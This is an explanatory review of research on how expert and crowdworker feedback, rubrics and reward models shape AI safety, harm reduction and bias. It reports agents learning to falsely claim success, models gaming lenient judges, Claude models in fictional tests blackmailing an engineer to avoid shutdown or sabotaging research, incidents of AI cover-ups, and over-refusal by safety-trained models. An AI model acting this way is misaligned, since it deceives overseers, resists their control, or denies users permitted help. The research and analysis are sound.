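In one example, a user asked for code that would convert every possible query from one database language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit this and specify which queries it could convert. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and didn't mention the problem. The judge using the model-written rubric rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case. An agent trained on that rubric would learn to claim success at impossible tasks.

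Models have since got better at drafting rubrics. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts five rubrics, keeps the best, adds missing criteria and deletes misleading ones. The researchers ranked eight models' answers with these rubrics and with experts' rubrics, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.43, which is a loose match. Training a small model on the automatic rubrics raised its HealthBench score by about a fifth, but the researchers didn't train another on the physicians' rubrics for comparison. They recommend that experts always review the drafts. The loose match supports that advice, although their employer, Handshake AI, stands to gain from it because it belongs to a business that recruits trainers.

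Experts' rubrics have faults too. Tkachenko and colleagues left one set of chemistry tasks out of their study because the expert-written criteria were vague and set inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small gain from training on expert-curated criteria, from 0.756 to 0.795 out of 1. However, the researchers chose the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts on which they reported the gain, so the true gain is probably smaller.

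*AdaRubric* (2026) had five domain experts rate rubrics for 60 tasks, including tasks on websites. On a five-point scale, rubrics written by a model scored 4.3 for relevance and 4.1 for completeness, while experts' rubrics scored 4.6 and 4.5. The experts' rubrics covered more of the unusual situations, such as a website that limits how often a visitor can send requests. The model's rubrics were still good enough to train on. Partway through training, an agent rewarded using these rubrics completed 27.4% of web tasks, compared with 18.7% for an agent rewarded using a single overall score from GPT-4.

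Experts probably use their time best by providing a sound solution, then checking a model's draft rubric for missing edge cases and requirements that can't be met. The evidence for this comes from question answering and from experts' opinions of the rubrics, because none of these studies trained the same agent on both expert-written and model-written rubrics.

### Collecting points without doing the job well

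Because the rubric has no penalty for false alarms, an agent on the payments task could earn the five points by listing every invoice that looks remotely suspicious. The list would include the three real duplicates, but the finance director would have to sort through hundreds of false alarms to find them.

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied this problem in medical and scientific question answering. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, training rewards rose, but a panel of three stronger models increasingly disagreed with them. In the medical run, the share of newly earned points that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% near the start to 65% by the end, often because the answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a better judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is another reason for caution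 about their scores.

Even with a better judge, training had drawbacks. A panel of models compared answers from before and after training. When it used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. The same training had raised the model's HealthBench score, so a higher score on that test doesn't guarantee better answers overall. Physicians might have valued the extra detail more than the panel did.

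*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect the problem during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to score well with that particular training judge. This comparison wouldn't detect the false alarms in the payments memo, because even a perfect judge would award the five points. Someone who knows the work has to notice that the rubric is incomplete and add a criterion.

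### Testing agents on professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks based on professionals' actual work. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and the professionals who helped create them had 14 years' experience on average. The researchers released 220 of the tasks publicly. In October 2025 they reported that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work, and that performance was improving roughly linearly. Those models are now more than a year old. *GDPval* also measures only the quality of finished work, so it doesn't show how much experts' rubrics or corrections contributed to the models' progress.

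Tests of this kind cover a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 tests of agents to official lists of tasks in 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had at least one task with five or more test questions. The tests covered lawyers' tasks well but barely covered those of legal secretaries and court clerks, although AI could affect all three occupations to a similar degree. Mercor, which sells the kind of data that would fill these gaps, estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. It calls the figures provisional because they depend on which tests it chose.

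### Who writes the tasks?

Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment platform and turned to training data when AI developers asked it to find professionals. According to The Star, by August 2026 it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each on average. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) reports that Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing also recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors. Slashdot's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, puts Mercor's contract rates at $20 to $185 an hour. Surge AI offered start-up chief executives and venture capital partners up to $1,000 an hour.

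High hourly rates don't make the work secure. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. One person Dzieza interviewed enjoyed her first project but lost it a few days after starting. Almost all the interviewees said that as a project went on, the demands grew while the time allowed and the pay shrank. Monitoring software recorded their work to the second. A television writer switched it off to read instructions and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its time limit, for fear of losing the job.

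These conditions probably make the data worse. One retail specialist began asking chatbots for help as the time for each task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. The criteria that hurried experts leave out of a rubric are likely to be the unusual ones, which gave experts their advantage in *AdaRubric*. However, Dzieza's interviews don't measure the quality of the data, and people with grievances may have been more willing to talk. Mercor and its competitors say the monitoring is necessary to record hours accurately and prevent cheating.

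Secrecy may do as much damage as haste. Managers referred to the customer only as "the client" and often didn't explain what a project was for. Contracts barred trainers who worked out the client's name from telling even their colleagues. An accountant can't sensibly decide how many points to deduct for an unapproved payment without knowing whether the agent will only draft memos or will also have access to the company's bank account.

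### Do the rubrics cover harm to other people?

The accountant's rubric protects the company from an unapproved payment, but it has no penalty for accusing a supplier of fraud over an honest mistake or for copying employees' bank details into the memo. A finance director might be satisfied with the result in either case, and the supplier or employees harmed would have no say in the score.

Mahmoud and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how common such gaps are. They sorted the criteria in a large collection of automatically generated rubrics and found that 90.2% of the points rewarded an answer for including something. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding something or on the answer being correct, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria. Physicians apparently think more about what can go wrong, though the two collections contain different questions. The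 8.6% and 22.5% also cover ordinary errors, so the shares concerned with harm to third parties must be smaller.

Models seem to be particularly weak at writing this kind of criterion. On the safety questions in *RubricBench*, Gemini 3 Flash chose the right answer about 25% of the time with its own rubrics (worse than guessing) and 91% with human ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing all "pitfall" criteria from a set of model-written rubrics left the trained model's score unchanged, at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

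All of this evidence comes from written answers, but an agent can also do harm through its actions. A professional's idea of a successful task may not be enough to determine which actions are acceptable. For example, a rubric criterion could reward an agent either for stopping at a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, or for getting past it. The website's owner has more at stake in that choice than the user does. A second reviewer could help by asking who else each action might affect and checking that the penalty for serious harm exceeds all the points an agent could earn by causing it.

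## Does trainers' feedback reduce harmful output?

Developers who want a model to do less harm usually ask trainers to judge harm directly, because the most helpful answer is sometimes the most harmful. InstructGPT's trainers put helpfulness first, and the model wrote toxic text when asked. DeepMind had people test Sparrow against a list of rules, while Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

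### Learning what to avoid

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and a separate set of 44,000 for harm. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model to do something useful, such as editing a document, and picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harm, they tried to provoke the model, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic then treated the other reply as the better one in training.

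These trainers were not experts. Anthropic found them on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and at one stage about 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The company kept people whose conversations with the model were varied and well written, and did not check whether they agreed with anyone else about harm. Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time on a sample of about 320 comparisons.

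The feedback still reduced harm. Anthropic trained some models on the helpfulness data alone and others on both the helpfulness and harm data, and people found it far easier to get harmful replies from the helpfulness-only models. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the models trained on both as significantly more harmless. Both kinds of model went through RLHF, so the difference comes from the judgments about harm rather than from post-training in general. Few other experiments separate these two effects so well. But crowdworkers also judged the results, so the comparison shows that the models learned to avoid what crowdworkers considered harmful, which a clinician or lawyer might define differently.

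Training on feedback about harm also made early versions overreact. They often gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, and told users to seek therapy or professional help if they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Suppose a user wants to humiliate a coworker, and the model offers either a cruel joke or a detailed plan. The crowdworker picks the plan as more harmful, so the joke goes into the training data as the better reply, and the conversation continues from the plan. Neither reply shows the model how to talk the user out of it. A flat refusal would score higher than both, and refusing is much easier to learn than being helpful.

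Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues also advised other developers to have trainers pick the best reply instead of the worst. They hoped a model could then learn to explain why a request was harmful and persuade the user to drop it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation".

### Scoring harm separately

A single score has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models mainly on judgments of one, the models did much worse than chance at predicting judgments of the other. A reward model trained to score complete instructions highly will also give high scores to complete instructions for a burglary.

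Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, kept judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness apart throughout training. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt for helpfulness and, separately, for harmlessness. A crowdworker could therefore record that instructions for a crime were both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, without having to decide which mattered more.

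The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives unsafe answers a score above zero and safe answers a score below zero. Reinforcement learning then aims for the highest average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, it maximizes this quantity:

reward − λ × cost

Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit, so that harm counts for more, and lowers it when the cost is below the limit, so that helpfulness counts for more. The table applies two values of λ to invented scores for a user who wants to read a partner's private messages.

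| Reply | Reward | Cost | Total if λ is 0.5 | Total if λ is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives working instructions | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Refuses in one line | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Declines, explains why and suggests how to raise the suspicion | 2 | −1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Giving instructions scores higher than a bare refusal only when λ is low. The thoughtful reply scores highest whether λ is low or high, because helpfulness is scored separately and a bare refusal can't match its helpfulness score. But reinforcement learning can reward that reply only if the model sometimes writes it.

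Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a small open model, through three rounds of this training. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of the original model's answers to a set of test prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo ratings, a scoring system also used to rank chess players, were 238 points higher than the original's for harmlessness and 364 points higher for helpfulness. Those gains correspond to being preferred over the original model in about 80% and 89% of comparisons.

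For comparison, the researchers asked crowdworkers for a single overall preference between the same first-round answers. The crowdworkers agreed with one another 61.65% of the time, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when judging these separately. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. The researchers also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none did as well as an adjustable λ. Asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately is therefore a cheap improvement that requires no experts.

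The fall from 53% to 2% is still a generous estimate of what such feedback can do. Alpaca-7B had a lot of room to improve because its initial rate of harmful answers was so high. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model and added the prompts that worked to its training. The test included held-back prompts from the same attacks. All the training and testing involved single questions, while much real harm develops over long conversations.

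A limit on the average cost also allows rare disasters. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49 and the model passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet its limit. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a stricter standard: every version of a model that runs during training must stay within the limits, including experimental versions used only to collect feedback.

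### What 170 clinicians did for ChatGPT

Some harmful replies are hard for a crowdworker to recognize. For example, if a chatbot agrees with a man who believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, the reply may relieve him and look kind to the crowdworker, but it can strengthen his delusion. OpenAI sought help from clinicians with conversations like this in 2025, when it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model.

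OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health, while others analyzed the model's responses from a clinical point of view, rated the safety of responses from different models, or advised OpenAI on its general approach.

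In one of OpenAI's examples, a user describes the aircraft delusion. The improved reply takes the user's fear seriously, states clearly that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, offers exercises to calm panic, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. In another, a user would rather talk to AI than to people, and the model replies warmly but encourages the user to spend time with others. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 tended to do the opposite.

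To evaluate the update, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT's replies fell short in real use, had clinicians compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each subject.

| Subject | Fewer failures in real use | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Compliant replies in automated tests, August to October |
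|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% to 97% |

The automated results are success rates, so they must be converted to failure rates before they can be compared with the others. In the tests on psychosis and mania, compliance rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The difference of 65 percentage points matches the 65% in real use only by coincidence. Calculated the same way, failures fell by 61% on suicide and self-harm and by 94% on emotional reliance.

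### Why the three measures differ

OpenAI's clinicians compared the update with GPT-4o, while its automated tests and estimates from real use compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. This difference can't explain the whole gap between the results. If the clinicians had graded the same conversations as the automated tests, in the same way, the update would have failed 61% as often as GPT-4o on psychosis and mania, and 11% as often as the August GPT-5. That would mean the August model failed more than five times as often as GPT-4o, which is hard to believe.

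The conversations differed too. OpenAI chose unusually difficult ones for its tests, and it built the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models had handled badly. That favors the newer model, because even if both models failed equally often but on different conversations, the older one would look much worse when tested on its own failures.

In real use, the relevant conversations are hard to find. OpenAI estimates that about 100 in a million messages (0.01%) show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those but wrongly flagged 0.1% of all other messages would also flag about 1,000 ordinary ones. OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to miss fewer emergencies. An estimate based on flagged conversations may therefore partly reflect how the model treats people who are in no danger.

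Models graded the automated tests, and they may be more lenient than specialists. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* cites a 2025 study in which three older models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than suicide experts did. If the graders were equally lenient toward the old and new versions of GPT-5, both scores would be too high, which wouldn't necessarily create a false improvement. However, the new version's true failure rate would be higher than the measured 8%.

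The clinicians' comparison is the most convincing of the three because people who treat these conditions judged the replies, but they agreed with one another on only 71–77% of them. OpenAI calls the graders independent but also describes their review as part of the collaboration in which clinicians shaped the model's behavior.

### How much was due to the clinicians?

None of these measures isolates the clinicians' contribution. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior in sensitive conversations, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides both to train the model and to measure the result. A rise in compliance therefore shows that the model learned to follow the guides, but it shows better care only if the guides are right.

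OpenAI also changed the product by giving users more access to crisis hotlines, redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and adding reminders to take breaks. The 65% improvement on suicide and self-harm in real use reflects these safeguards as well as the new model.

Results on other subjects suggest that a more general improvement in training played a part. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the same two versions of GPT-5 on nine kinds of disallowed content outside mental health, such as threats and advice on crime. The October version did better on eight and slightly worse on extremism. The failure rate on sexually exploitative content fell from 21.5% to 9.0%, a 58% reduction, close to the 61% reduction on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI may have worked on those subjects separately, but it didn't attribute the gains to mental health clinicians.

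The much larger gains on psychosis and emotional reliance are harder to explain without work aimed at those subjects. Clinicians helped define that work and wrote examples for it, so they probably contributed to the gains. OpenAI hasn't reported training a comparison model without the clinicians' responses, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

### Tests by other researchers

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on prompts that another group had designed to draw out harmful advice. They also tested Ash, a chatbot for mental health support that its developers trained on therapy records and experts' annotations. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

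| Subject of the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 12% | 44% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Eating disorders | 18% | 58% | 54% | 8.4% |
| Substance use | 31% | 54% | 45% | 9.9% |

Both later models did worse than GPT-5 on every subject, so a newer version can be less safe than an older one. However, four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They also tested the OpenAI models without ChatGPT's standing instructions or other safeguards, so the results don't show how ChatGPT would have replied. On a separate set of clearly dangerous requests, all the models responded appropriately nearly every time.

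The models had more trouble with requests that were neither plainly dangerous nor plainly safe. In another part of the study, the researchers asked 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5.2 answered the highest-risk questions directly 0.2% of the time, and those in the next group 56% of the time. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review that covers mostly older models, similarly found that chatbots did adequately when the risk was very high or very low but failed in between. Clinical training may be most useful for these intermediate cases, since an untrained person can recognize an explicit request for a suicide method.

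A more independent test gives some support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,046 messages from people who appeared to be in crisis. GPT-5-nano, a small GPT-5 model, rarely gave a harmful reply, while GPT-4o-mini did so markedly more often. A model graded the replies using a protocol designed by psychologists and others, and the researchers checked its grades against experts' ratings. All five models handled indirect signs of danger poorly and relied on formulaic replies. The researchers tested smaller models than those OpenAI's clinicians compared, so they didn't check the October update itself.

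Clinicians can also look for failures in real conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with 20,000 sessions on Ash. A separate safety filter checked these sessions for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Clinicians found 80 sessions where the filter missed such signs, and in 77 of them Ash itself had directed the user to crisis services. This is a good reason to train the model as well as filter its conversations. The clinicians read only sessions that another model had flagged, so they may have missed other failures.

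Some state governments argue that ChatGPT remains dangerous. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa and seven other states filed lawsuits under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that outside experts review its policies and the model's behavior. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Even if the states prove that particular conversations did harm, that wouldn't show whether such conversations became rarer after the clinicians' work.

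### Do corrections carry over to new situations?

Trainers can correct only a tiny fraction of the situations a model will meet, so the value of their work depends on how the model behaves in the rest. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a case where safety training had failed to carry over. In fictional tests, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools. It had worked well for a chatbot, but it did not prepare the model to behave well with access to a company's email.

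Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. In their tests, the model had a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explained the ethical reasons | about 3% |
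| Nearly three times as much of this material with reasons | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

Showing the model the right action thousands of times helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons helped much more, even though the assistant's actions were equally good in both sets of examples. The most efficient examples were conversations in which a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The model learned to resist temptation from these conversations, although only the user faced it in them. They used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of examples in which the model itself was tempted.

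The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude drafted each reply in these conversations, then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehavior rate in the tests was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training.

Training directly on situations like those in the test can even be risky. It reduced misbehavior in the test but made no difference in a broader set of automated audits, so a developer who relied on the test would think the model was safe and lose a way of detecting the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such situations, almost never committed blackmail in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer kind of training.

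Claude wrote this training material, so the experiment doesn't test human trainers, but it suggests that they should explain their corrections. For example, a clinician could write that a reply should comfort the user without confirming the delusion, because confirming it makes it harder to give up. A model might apply that reasoning to a delusion about neighbors or food, while a preferred reply about aircraft might teach it only about aircraft. OpenAI's published results cover conversations, so they don't show what an agent would do if the same user asked it to send threatening letters to an airline.

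Human preferences may also be a poor guide outside the situations where trainers gave them. Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's RLHF to select the best examples of the assistant resisting temptation. This worked even less well than keeping every example in which it behaved properly. They think the reward model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

Other methods also worked to some extent. Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, and the improvement survived later reinforcement learning. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of similar documents tended to disappear after training in reasoning and didn't extend to realistic tests of chats and agents. Differences in the later training may partly explain the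 conflicting results. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment targeted harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce what the documents had taught, while OpenAI's targeted reasoning.

The documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning can change what it learns from corrections. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them the same fine-tuning, and found that the models could end up with different values. Two models given the same corrections could therefore behave differently in situations the corrections didn't cover.

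Anthropic has become more cautious about how broadly its training changes Claude's behavior. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads work on examining models' internal activity, and gives as one reason for it the growing number of real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This doesn't contradict the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, which Kutasov and colleagues presented as only part of a solution, but it makes it unwise to assume that a method that worked in three fictional tests will also work in real use.

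### Refusals and lost safety training

A model can avoid harmful replies by saying very little. Ash had by far the lowest rate of harmful replies in the tests by Stamatis and colleagues, but it also avoided questions that posed almost no danger. It directly answered the suicide questions that clinicians had rated lowest-risk only about 5% of the time, while all three GPT-5 models always did. Parents, nurses and students have good reasons to ask such questions, and a parent who gets no answer may miss a warning sign. Some of Ash's indirect replies may still have been useful, and its developers might reasonably want a therapy product to be more careful than a general chatbot. But training on experts' annotations didn't prevent excessive caution here.

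OpenAI's automated tests could miss excessive caution. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, whose scores on psychosis and emotional reliance match those in the announcement, explains that the graders checked whether a reply contained anything that OpenAI's policies disallow. A model that refused to discuss any sensitive subject could therefore score very well. To detect this, developers also have to test harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones and count each unnecessary refusal as a failure. Experts could help by identifying which alarming questions are routine in their field, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose.

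Safety work can also coincide with small losses in factual accuracy. The October version of GPT-5 answered 44% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 46% for the August version. The rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI didn't identify the cause, and the differences are small enough that they may be unrelated to the clinicians' feedback.

Later fine-tuning can weaken what trainers have taught. Developers often train a finished model further to add a skill or adapt it for a customer, which changes some of the parameters that safety training adjusted. If the new examples never require the model to handle a dangerous request well, nothing in them preserves that ability. This can happen even when the new training doesn't concern a dangerous subject. For example, models trained to write insecure code have gone on to give harmful advice about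 unrelated matters. Mixing safety examples into the new training can help, but a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records should repeat the safety tests afterward, even if clinicians approved the original model.

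## Does trainers' feedback reduce social bias?

Suppose an employer uses a model to rate job applicants based on short messages they wrote. Any trainer would mark down a response that insulted an applicant's race. But if the model rates one applicant 4 out of 5 and another 3 because of their dialects, both ratings look reasonable. The prejudice shows only when someone gives the model the same message in two dialects and compares the scores.

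Overt bias is much easier to correct than covert bias. In experiments, ordinary feedback has usually reduced the prejudice that models express when asked about a group, but it has done little to reduce the prejudice in their indirect judgments. None of the experiments tested expert feedback separately.

### How researchers measure bias

Researchers can test a model for overt bias most simply by asking it how strongly it agrees that men belong with careers and women with families, for example, or which adjectives describe Black people.

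BBQ, one of the tests that DeepMind gave Sparrow, consists of questions about two people from different groups, often without enough information to answer. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) explains that the score for these ambiguous questions combines the balance between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers with the model's accuracy. If a model correctly answers "I don't know" to 90 questions out of 100, gives a stereotyped answer to eight and contradicts the stereotype in two, the balance is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. Multiplying this by the error rate of 10% gives a score of 0.06. A model can therefore score close to zero because it seldom guesses, even if most of its guesses follow stereotypes.

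StereoSet, like the CrowS-Pairs test that OpenAI used on InstructGPT, uses pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. A model counts as neutral if it gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability in half of the pairs. These tests measure something between overt and covert bias, because the sentences name a group but nobody asks the model for an opinion.

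Word-association tests are more indirect. Psychologists measure how quickly people pair words such as "female" and "career". With a model, researchers record which words it pairs, for example whether it matches "wallet" and "revolver" with "black" or "white".

Matched-guise probing, a test of covert bias, doesn't name a group at all. In the original experiments, people heard recordings in two dialects and judged the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the method to language models. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured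 the probability of various adjectives as the next word. A trait's association with African American English is:

average of ln(probability after African American English / probability after Standard American English)

The table works this out for the word "lazy", using three pairs of messages and invented probabilities.

| Pair | After African American English | After Standard American English | Ratio | Logarithm |
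|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.20% | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.30% | 0.20% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The average is 0.29, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.34, so this model makes "lazy" about 34% more likely when the writer uses African American English. A score of zero would mean dialect made no difference on average, and a negative score would mean the model associated the trait more with Standard American English.

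Both versions of a message mean the same thing, so content can't explain the difference. Hofmann and colleagues also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is more realistic but lets differences in topic affect the result. They also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard English couldn't adequately explain their results.

### What changed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

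Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The top adjectives these two models produced were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named Black people, but all negative, such as "lazy", when it contained only text in African American English. Across the models, the stereotypes elicited by dialect alone were more negative than any that American studies had recorded in people since 1933.

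To study the effect of human feedback, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor, GPT-3, which had no such training. They measured stereotype strength as the average association for adjectives that Americans chose for Black people in 1933, minus the average for other adjectives. Favorability is how positively people rate the model's top five adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
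|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt favorability | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert favorability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, and neither covert measure changed significantly. These results are the source of the widely repeated finding that human feedback hides racism without removing it. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues also say that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice. The table doesn't establish that, because the rise from 0.153 to 0.187 could easily be chance. The gap between overt and covert bias widened because overt bias fell.

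The comparison used nine prompts per model, so it could have missed a modest improvement in covert bias too. It also isolates the effect of human feedback only if the two commercial models didn't differ in any other important way, which outsiders can't check. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the result occurred because common datasets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

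### Controlled training experiments

Researchers can remove much of the uncertainty about GPT-3.5 by training an open model themselves. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They used DPO, the related method ORPO, and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning.

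They then plotted each trait's association with African American English against how favorable the trait is. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero. Llama 3 produced a U-shaped curve, with very good and very bad traits tied to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. GPT-3.5's associations with African American English were uniformly negative. Llama 3's were not, but dialect still affects its judgment. None of the three methods changed the curve much, though they changed the overt results more.

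The figures for DPO help explain why. In the covert test, when the texts had matching meanings, training raised the traits' association with African American English by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. Good and bad traits rose together, so their associations changed little relative to one another. In the overt test, the average change was −0.365 and the standard deviation was 0.232, so some traits moved much further than others. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, as it does for many developers, the average change in the covert associations was only 0.053.

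Barnhart and colleagues also got similar results with longer training, two other preference datasets and a different base model, Mistral. They then had GPT-3.5 translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into African American English. Training on the translations raised the traits' associations by 0.157, again almost uniformly.

That last experiment has limits as a test of dialect data. The translations were written by a model with covert prejudice, and the data exposed Llama 3 to the dialect without showing that a message deserves the same judgment in either dialect. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that their preference data was not designed to fix covert bias, and that they trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited the change.

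Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, reached a similar result with word associations. They trained two small Llama 3.2 models, of one and three billion parameters, on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and tested them every 100 steps. As DPO went on, the models agreed with fewer stereotyped statements, and in the larger one agreement fell almost to zero, but the stereotypes in their word associations stayed within a stable range. Because Zhao and colleagues followed the same models through training on known data, this is good evidence about the effect of training on crowdworkers' preferences, at least for models of this size.

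In the test on gender and occupation, six larger models already on the market produced the stereotyped pairing 73% to 100% of the time but agreed with the stereotype at most 55% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash always produced the stereotyped pairing but agreed with the stereotype in 38% of trials.

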